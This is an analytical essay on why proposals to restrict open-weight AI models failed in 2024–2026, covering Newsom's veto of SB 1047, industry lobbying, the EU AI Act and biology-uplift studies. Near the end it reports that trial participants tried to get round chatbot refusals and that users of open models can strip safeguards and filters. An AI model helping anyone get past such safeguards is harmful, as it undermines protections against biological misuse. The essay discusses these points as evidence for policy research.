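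Newsom gave the first strong hint of his view on 17 September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development in general and said of California's AI industry, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." *Will Silicon Valley's AI future shift?* (Crowley, 2024) reported that he feared a chilling effect on the open-source community. Open source was probably part of what worried him that day, but it is difficult to tell how large a part.

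Newsom's veto message, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, made three main objections. The first was that size is a poor proxy for risk. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, and did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions, handling sensitive data or operating in a high-risk setting. It would therefore apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

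He then argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models that the bill did not cover might be just as dangerous or more so. He also warned that the bill might curtail innovation.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and to risk assessments by his own agencies. He agreed with Wiener, though, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

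### Were those the real reasons?

Many of the bill's supporters thought the veto message was a pretext. They mainly criticized the passage on smaller models, which seemed to fault the bill for doing too little. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill, and suggested that the real causes were concern for the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who doubted that a single person in California believed the official explanation and accused Newsom of serving lobbyists. He also quoted Michael Cohen, who said that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time if he had found the bill too narrow.

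The timing casts doubt on Newsom's objection that the bill was too narrow. Twelve days before the veto, he was worrying in public that it would discourage development, and someone with that worry does not usually want the same duties extended to small companies. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his own office while the bill was moving through the legislature. This is only Wiener's account, but if it is accurate, Newsom passed up the obvious way to get a bill he considered more comprehensive.

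Newsom signed SB 53 a year later even though it kept SB 1047's computing threshold, which also suggests that size was not a decisive objection in 2024. The important difference is that SB 53 has no shutdown duty and does not prohibit unreasonably risky releases. When he issued the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics to advise him, so he may have changed his mind about thresholds in the meantime. But it seems more likely that he could accept a size threshold when the duties attached to it were light.

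The bill's focus on size had drawn criticism before Newsom's veto. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who strongly favoured the bill, had conceded that models just above the threshold might prove "completely harmless", while one trained with a tenth of the computing power might someday be dangerous. From 2027, regulators could have changed the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum training cost. If dangerous models became cheap to train, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them.

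Newsom's objections were also more consistent than the bill's supporters acknowledged. A governor who wants to regulate AI by how people use it can reasonably object that a size threshold misses small models used in hospitals while burdening large ones that answer customer-service questions. Mowshowitz granted that this position was coherent, but he thought it was wrong and would fail against catastrophic risks because a capable model can be turned to almost any use. Newsom's record suggests that he did hold this view. In the 30 days before the veto, he signed more than a dozen AI bills, many of them directed at particular uses such as deepfakes.

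Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is harder to assess. Some opponents took it at face value, and *A victory for innovation and open source*, a comment celebrating the veto, praised him for it. The bill's threshold was not based on studies of dangerous models, because no model that large existed when the committee analysed the bill. But that would be true of almost any law written before the models it covers exist, and Newsom had said in the same message that the state should not wait for a disaster. He did not explain what evidence would have been enough.

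A less cynical version of the pretext theory comes from Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego. He told KQED that few people in Sacramento had the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects, and suggested that a veto may have looked safer with so many voices in the industry warning of harm. This is speculation, as Kousser made clear, but it accounts for both the September remarks and the veto message. A governor who was unsure about the bill and worried about California's lead in AI would have had good reason to veto it, and even more to explain the veto in terms of public safety.

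On this evidence, Newsom's claim that the bill was too narrow was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. His preference for regulating how AI is used and his concern for the industry seem sincere, although nobody outside his office can tell how much of that concern came from lobbyists. The evidence that he meant to protect open weights in particular is mainly one remark at a conference, made after the legislature had removed the provision that threatened them most.

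## Did lobbying by open-source groups and companies stop the mandates?

Lobbying by companies and campaigners led the legislature to weaken SB 1047 and probably helped persuade Newsom to veto it. In Europe, three governments and the French developer Mistral fought binding rules on AI models and got part of what they wanted, though nobody in Brussels had proposed making structured access compulsory. Lobbying explains much less about the federal bills, because most of them never came close to a vote.

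### Who defends open weights, and what they earn from them

A mandate would have hurt Meta and Mistral most, because they published the weights of their own models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's. Mistral gives away some models to win users and sells access to other models.

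Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face profit when many organisations run models, no matter who trained them. Nvidia sells the chips, and if only a few companies could run the best models, it would have fewer customers, each with more bargaining power. IBM sells software and services to businesses, some of which want to keep their data on their own machines. Hugging Face distributes model weights, so a ban on publishing the weights of models above some threshold would cut off its most popular new models.

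Investors have mixed interests. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns part of Mistral and of many start-ups that save money by building on free models. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator also own stakes in OpenAI. A mandate would have hurt some of their investments and perhaps helped others.

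Mozilla and many academics wanted models they could study and build on, but had no product that a mandate would have destroyed. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, asked how universities would train students without access to suitable models. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) publicised her warning that restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Andrew Ng, another Stanford researcher, argued that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

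Some of the academics also had financial interests in AI, however. Li had recently co-founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board in 2024. Both had defended open research for years, so their financial interests don't show that they were insincere. But it is inaccurate to describe them simply as people with nothing to gain, as their supporters usually do. Mozilla fits that description more clearly, as do the many researchers who need model weights for their experiments and own no AI company.

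### The campaign against SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Senator Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim had a small basis in fact, since under the bill at the time a developer could have committed perjury by lying to the state in a certification, though not by honestly failing to foresee a misuse.

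Google opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta expressed "concerns", according to a committee analysis that Transformer cites. Every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a trade group that did. Trade group membership is weak evidence of a company's own view, as Transformer acknowledges. But *California's Approach to AI Governance*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also found that most of the companies the bill would have covered, including OpenAI, had major reservations.

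After the veto, Ng published *A victory for innovation and open source*, in which he thanked the people he thought were responsible. He credited Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, with organising "significant community efforts", and Garry Tan with rallying Y Combinator. He also named Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Li and her Stanford institute, "who connected with politicians". His list includes people with both large and small financial interests, and it suggests they worked closely together.

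The cost of the campaign against SB 1047 is hard to establish because California requires employers of lobbyists to report only a quarterly total. Google reported more than $10.7 million in lobbying for the third quarter of 2024, when the legislature passed the bill and Newsom vetoed it. It had spent $6.2 million in total lobbying California officials from 2005 to 2023, according to LAist. CalMatters (2024) found that nearly $10 million of the quarter's spending went to two associations that ran advertisements against a pair of bills to make tech companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047.

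The other disclosed sums are small. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on lobbying in California in all of 2024, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz spent $300,000 in 2025, a record for the firm, so it must have reported less in 2024, the year of SB 1047. These figures don't measure influence very well, because a website and an open letter cost little and a phone call from a major donor costs nothing.

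Supporters of the bill think personal access mattered more than advertising. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an angry opinion piece, says that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. It also says that Ron Conway, a Democratic donor close to Newsom with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. If these accounts are right, opponents had easy access to Newsom, whose decision was the only one they still needed. No public record establishes whether Kinney or Conway changed Newsom's mind.

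### Eight members of Congress

Opponents also had help from Newsom's own party. On 7 August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener objecting to the bill's treatment of open models. She argued in the letter, which the committee's Democrats published, that small companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies release them. She said that if the original developer were liable for misuse by others, its "natural response" would be to stop releasing its models. She also objected to kill switches.

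Eight days later, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. They thought it unreasonable to expect developers to fully control what users do with their products.

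Some of the influential opposition was directed at an outdated version of the bill. By August the legislature had narrowed the shutdown duty so that it no longer covered copies that other people had downloaded, yet Lofgren and Li were both still warning about kill switches. The eight members wrote to Newsom on the same day that Wiener announced his last major round of amendments. The worry about liability was still fair, since a company like Meta could have faced a lawsuit over a derivative model.

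Google was a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, as Transformer's opinion piece notes, but this is limited evidence that the donations influenced them. Members of Congress from Silicon Valley receive money from local companies and also represent the people who work there, so they could have reached the same position without the donations. Their arguments about open source closely resembled Mozilla's. Their letters probably mattered because they let a Democratic governor veto a Democratic bill without appearing to side only with venture capitalists.

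### The groups that supported the bill

The three co-sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Labour unions, including the actors' union, supported the bill, as did AI researchers and some employees of the leading companies. Polls suggested that 77 percent of Californians supported it, though few respondents probably knew more about the bill than the pollster told them. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had mobilised a network of AI companies and produced opposition out of proportion to public opinion.

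Supporters also won some changes. In June the Assembly's privacy committee recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers, and the legislature expanded that protection. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that the recommendation came shortly after a public letter from Google and OpenAI workers, who complained that existing protections covered only illegal activity.

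Opponents accused SB 1047's supporters of having a financial interest as well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools, and critics said the bill would bring it customers. He gave up his stake while the bill was pending. Wealthy philanthropists also backed the sponsors' cause, but the sponsors had much less commercial support than their opponents, and no large company had built its business around the bill's passage.

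Both chambers of the legislature still passed the bill by wide margins, so its opponents needed the governor to block it.

### The European Union: France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and wrote it mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many purposes. Its text covered these models even if the developer released them under an open-source licence. GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and several research groups responded in July by asking, in a joint paper, for lighter treatment of open-source developers.

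The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on the models themselves and circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first. Developers would publish a document describing each model, and the law would regulate applications, where the three governments thought the risks lay. They wanted light rules for all foundation models, including hosted ones, rather than a special exemption for open weights.

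Mistral, which had published the weights of its first model that September, had an obvious interest in this position. It also had good connections in Paris. One of its founding advisers, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, argued publicly that the Act should remain a product safety law and not regulate the underlying models. In Germany, the developer Aleph Alpha made a similar case. President Macron defended the French position as industrial policy, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

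The three governments got part of what they wanted. The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December 2023 set two tiers of binding duties for developers. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements if they also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

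That exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Developers of such models must run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, even if they publish the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, models also don't qualify for the exemption if their licences restrict who may use them, and Meta's Llama licence requires very large companies to seek permission.

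None of these duties forbids publication. The duty to reduce systemic risks could come close if a developer found a danger that it could contain only by hosting the model. But what counts as adequate mitigation under the Act is open to dispute, so the Act at most indirectly mandates structured access for a small number of very dangerous models.

Article 93 goes further and lets the Commission request that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power applies case by case, like those in the American bills of 2026, and is just as weak against copies that people have already downloaded.

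Mistral's later conduct embarrassed some of its defenders. In February 2024, weeks after the member states had approved the text, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not publish. Several members of the European Parliament complained that the company had presented itself as a European champion of openness while negotiating with Microsoft. Mistral had consistently wanted freedom from rules on models, whether or not it published their weights.

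Lobbying in Brussels shaped the law but did not stop a structured access mandate, because the negotiators never considered one. The three governments failed to get self-regulation, and the negotiators eased the paperwork for open developers, as open-source groups had been requesting since July.

### Political money in 2025 and 2026

Spending rose sharply after the SB 1047 fight. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and their biggest clients were Microsoft, Meta and Google. CalMatters found that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics that year, about as much as the oil and gas industry spent on lobbying and campaigns.

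Most of the California money came from Meta. In July 2025 it transferred $20 million to its own committee, which supports candidates who favour fewer AI regulations. It spent another $4.6 million lobbying state officials, and Meta and Google each put $5 million into a joint committee called California Leads. Meta also made 34 donations to non-profits, totalling $1.2 million, at the request of California officials, including Governor Newsom. His spokesman said such donations do not influence his decisions.

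Nationally, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. Brockman also gave $26 million to President Trump's political committee MAGA Inc., according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

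These committees can have influence without winning many elections. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, told CalMatters that legislators see the "war chest" and worry about being targeted. The committees are modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee. Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against the tech industry, calls Fairshake a $260 million "blunt instrument" whose advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency. A legislator who fears becoming a target may never introduce a bill, which leaves no amendment or veto to study.

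This money came too late to affect SB 1047 or the federal proposals of 2023 and 2024. It also didn't prevent SB 53, which Newsom signed two months after Meta's transfer, though legislators had, among other changes, cut that bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The RAISE Act is the most likely case of influence, since Governor Hochul was negotiating its amendments while Leading the Future was attacking its author. That overlap doesn't prove influence, however, and she could also have found SB 53 attractive because another large state had already adopted it.

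### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, American companies learned that officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. They warned that a ban could create a monopoly for the AI giants, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. Two days later, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share a second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

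The letter asks for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a widely used technique and asks governments to deal with abuses through narrow rules. Many of the signatories' products benefit from cheap models, including distilled models made by other companies.

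The version of the letter that Nvidia published on 24 July had 25 signatories. They included publishers of weights (Meta, Mistral), sellers of hardware and services (Nvidia, Dell, IBM), investors (Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Emergence Capital) and companies that use AI in their products (Box, ServiceNow). The only familiar non-profits were Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Some interests were represented more than once. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed, and so did the American Innovators Network, a coalition that the two firms spearheaded, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*.

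Microsoft, which posted the letter on its own website, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The new names included Amazon, AMD, Intel, SpaceX, Siemens, Spotify and Uber, along with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own models. Hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which sell access to models that other developers have published, also signed. A ban on open weights would remove most of the models they offer. Google and OpenAI had also signed by then, although both keep their best models on their own servers.

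This was the broadest public coalition for open weights so far, but it formed after most of the proposals had already failed. It was responding to a threatened ban on using Chinese models, not a rule requiring American developers to host their own models. The letter therefore can't explain why the earlier proposals failed, though it is good evidence of the opposition a new mandate would face.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

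Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Critics said it declined because it sells access to hosted models and would benefit if cheaper open ones disappeared. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

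Amodei opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because people planning a cyberattack or a biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would not stop them. It would protect AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that attackers might have a large advantage in biology.

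Amodei was right that testing is different from a ban, but his proposal might not affect open and hosted models equally. As with the Romney group's bill, hosted models would pass more easily if regulators credited only safeguards that users can't remove. If failing meant no release, the test would work as a structured access mandate for the most dangerous models. Amodei says testing should show whether open models are riskier, and on that view the danger would justify such a result. The result would also help Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one.

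His critics did not accept the distinction. In August, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that any AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In posts quoted by Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he argued that models would wait in long lines for approval. This complaint about licensing and delay would apply equally to hosted models.

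### Which objections changed the proposals

The table lists the main objections alongside the changes that followed them. The order of events rules out some explanations, but it doesn't prove that an objection caused a change.

| Objection | Who pressed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The shutdown duty in SB 1047 could reach copies that strangers had downloaded | Open-source developers | The legislature limited it to copies the developer controls, in stages from June to August 2024 |
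| Developers would answer for what others do with their models | California Chamber of Commerce, Mozilla | Responsibility passed to anyone who did enough fine-tuning; a $10 million minimum followed in August |
| Developers could go to jail | Start-ups organised by Y Combinator | Civil penalties replaced perjury in August |
| The state could fine developers before any harm and would create a new regulator | Anthropic | Wiener confined fines to cases of harm or imminent threat and dropped the Frontier Model Division in August |
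| The law should regulate misuse, not models | NetChoice, Andrew Ng | No change before the veto |
| The EU should leave foundation models to codes of conduct | France, Germany and Italy | Binding duties in two tiers, with less paperwork for open models |

The most important change for open weights was the narrowing of the shutdown duty, which the legislature had begun by June, before Lofgren and her colleagues wrote their letters and before Li's warning. The best explanation is that open-source developers had found a real defect in the text, and that Wiener and the committees were willing to fix it. This was ordinary lobbying, and it removed much of what had made SB 1047 an indirect mandate without stopping the bill.

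Several of the August changes responded to requests from Anthropic, which published no open-weight models. Anthropic had told Wiener in July that it would support the bill if he amended it. After he made many of the changes it wanted, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's requests mainly concerned enforcement, so the resulting changes helped every large developer.

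Trade groups still opposed SB 1047 after it was amended. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted amendments "in good faith", but asked for a veto because the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener in August that his bill would hinder investment and create arbitrary obstacles for the industry. No exemption for open weights would have satisfied opponents who objected to regulating models at all. Open source was a sincere concern for Mozilla and many researchers, but for the best-funded opponents it was one of several arguments, and probably the most sympathetic one.

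### Would closed-model companies have gained from a mandate?

Companies that sell access to closed models would, on paper, benefit from a mandate. If the law kept every frontier model on its developer's servers, customers who now run a free one would have to pay for access, and a new company could not build a rival service from published weights. Ng and others have long suspected that talk of catastrophe is meant to limit competition in this way.

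In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Blumenthal and Hawley's Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Four months later the two senators included a licensing requirement in their framework. But OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Google also opposed SB 1047, although its best models were hosted rather than released as open weights, and a rule against open weights would have hurt Meta more.

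One reason may be that every proposal included duties that closed-model companies disliked. SB 1047 would have exposed them to lawsuits, outside audits and fines. The Romney group's bill would have let a federal office block their releases. No proposal banned open weights without adding duties for closed models, so the companies' opposition to these bills isn't evidence of how they would have responded to such a law. Google and OpenAI also publish smaller open-weight models, which gives them some reason to defend the practice.

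A company's signature also doesn't prove what it wants. OpenAI signed the July letter, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* noted claims that it was still lobbying against open weights. The Decoder didn't say who had made the claims or what OpenAI had allegedly asked for, so they show little more than distrust. It is clearer that no closed-model company publicly campaigned for a structured access mandate in 2024 or 2025, which left the idea without a backer as rich as its many wealthy opponents.

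### Where lobbying is a poor explanation

Lobbying can't explain much about proposals that stalled on their own. The Romney group introduced its bill two weeks before Congress ended, so it would have expired even if no company had opposed it. The Center for AI Policy's model bill had no sponsor at its launch. Britain's government postponed its bill before publishing the text. Companies may have discouraged legislators in private, and large contributions may have deterred some from trying, but their inaction would look the same if they had been busy or unconvinced.

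The AI Diffusion rule is the clearest counterexample to the claim that lobbying stopped the mandates. The Biden administration issued it even though Nvidia, the most valuable chip company in the world, publicly attacked its limits on chip exports. The same officials exempted published model weights because they thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

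## Did research show that open weights add to the risk?

By early 2024, researchers had shown that open-weight models worsened one kind of harm, sexual images of real people made without their consent. They had neither shown nor ruled out that open weights added to the risk of biological weapons, one of the main dangers named in the bills. The best-known experiments tested whether a chatbot helps people more than the internet does, but the case for a structured access mandate depends on whether a model that anyone can download adds more risk than an equally capable one that stays on its developer's servers.

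### The marginal-risk framework

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework for assessing what open-weight models add to a particular risk. They based it on threat modelling, which security specialists use to think through how someone might attack a computer system, and illustrated each step with an analysis of fake sexual images.

1. *Identify the threat.* Analysts specify who would misuse a model, how, and with what resources. In this case they are mostly individuals and online groups who alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
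2. *Estimate the existing risk.* People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 of them with older software.
3. *List the existing defences.* Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Users can fine-tune an open model to depict one particular person, and people without special skills can then use the result. Hosts of closed models can enforce rules against this, but users of open models easily get around them. Several real cases had already caused clear harm.
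5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.* Here the prospects are poor because the models run on a laptop or even a phone, though authorities could still go after versions built for this purpose.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Kapoor and colleagues assumed that people would go on misusing the models already in circulation, whatever safeguards developers built into later ones.

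Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this danger, but not to the danger of attackers using AI to search software for security flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for such searches for years, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. This second conclusion was a judgement about early 2024, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

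Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They concluded that none of these six studies was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though they did not call the studies wrong.

The finding on sexual images did little to support the case for a mandate on frontier models. The image generators involved were small enough to run on consumer devices, so a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would not have covered them. The federal bills and SB 1047 would therefore have done almost nothing about the harm with the best evidence.

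The framework also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no step for weighing the added risk against the benefits of openness, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Its results can also depend heavily on what analysts compare a release with, such as a hosted version of the same model or the world as it already is.

### Two biology trials in early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, a policy research organisation, in which researchers played attackers. Fifteen teams of three each planned a biological attack on behalf of an imaginary group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Four teams could use only the internet. The other eleven could also use one of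 two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which RAND did not name.

Eight experts in biology or security scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and on whether the group could carry it out. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan had to do well on both to rate highly. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. They concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with, but they had not measured how far beyond.

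OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI also gave a random half of each group access to GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five tasks covering the stages of an attack, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. Experts marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students.

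OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant. Critics objected to how the company reached that conclusion. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some apparent effects by chance, so they often apply a Bonferroni correction, which raises the standard of evidence for each comparison. OpenAI applied one, and acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

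Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake because the trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also pointed out that 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a worrying score on one task, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. But only five people reached that score in total, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 17 percent of the time. His stronger argument was that a trial with 25 people in each group can't prove that the model made no difference.

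Both trials had low statistical power, so they could easily have missed a real effect. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. RAND's trial had only four teams without a chatbot, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills probably mattered much more than access to a model. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating either result as conclusive. He noted that participants had only looked for information or written plans, and that nobody had tried to make anything.

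Both trials offer some indirect evidence, though neither set out to compare open and hosted models. Partway through its exercise, RAND added a team with a lot of chatbot experience because other teams were struggling to get past the models' safety features. According to Walsh, this team scored almost twice as high as the teams it was compared with. OpenAI gave its biologists a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'.

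Someone who downloads an open model and removes its safeguards has roughly that, a model that doesn't refuse. These results are what one would expect if safeguards matter. But the biologists also knew enough to ask better questions, and RAND's extra team was three people who were unusually good at reading research papers. Marcus asked at the time whether attackers would get more from open models without guardrails than from commercial models with them, and answered, "At present, we do not know."

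### NTIA recommends monitoring

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and recommend a policy. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, collected 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

NTIA adopted a strict version of marginal risk. It counted a risk only if publishing a model's weights made it greater than keeping them closed. The risk also had to exceed the risk from smaller AI models and other technology people already had, such as search engines. Finally, it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models whose weights were already public. NTIA included this last condition because a restriction works best on weights that haven't been published yet.

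A regulator would find it very hard to prove all of this in advance. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, as NTIA acknowledged, and their results reveal little about the next model. The agency warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released", which would be too late for an open model.

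NTIA's solution was to watch closed models for early warnings. Open models tend to reach similar capabilities within months or years, an interval NTIA called the "policymaking runway". In that time, the government could test the leading closed models and decide what to do before anyone published an equivalent open model. NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses for each danger ahead of time. The responses included mandatory structured access, but the agency said such a burdensome measure should require significant evidence of risk.

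NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024), the agency told the government not to restrict open weights "for currently available systems". It also stated, with more confidence than the research allowed, that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. But OpenAI had interpreted its own results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find such information.

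The evidence didn't show whether open weights added to the risk, so NTIA had to decide what the government should do without knowing. It recommended leaving publication legal, arguing that restrictions would prevent researchers from gathering the missing evidence and that American policy had long favoured wide access to digital technology. Seger and colleagues had faced the same uncertainty but leaned towards withholding some weights at first. Better trials would narrow this disagreement but might not end it, since the two sides differ over whether it would be worse to restrict weights unnecessarily or to release dangerous ones.

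NTIA's approach also required the government to spot danger and act on it quickly. The agency admitted that the United States did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks. A legislator could therefore have accepted NTIA's account of the evidence and still doubted that monitoring would work in time.

### Warning signs in 2025

In April 2025, a team led by Jasper Götting released the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. It focuses on practical know-how that is hard to find in textbooks. Expert virologists answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialties correctly. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. These results made it harder to argue that models only repeat what a search engine can find, but they didn't show that a beginner could use a model's advice to make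 a virus.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 the following month with its strongest safeguards to date. In a small trial it ran, people using the model had written plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It classed the system as "High" capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

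Both companies added filters that check conversations for dangerous biology. If these filters make a capable model safer, the same model would be more dangerous with its weights public, since users could run it without the filters. This is probably the best argument that open weights add to biological risk. But it is an inference from what the filters should do, and nobody had measured how many attackers they would stop.

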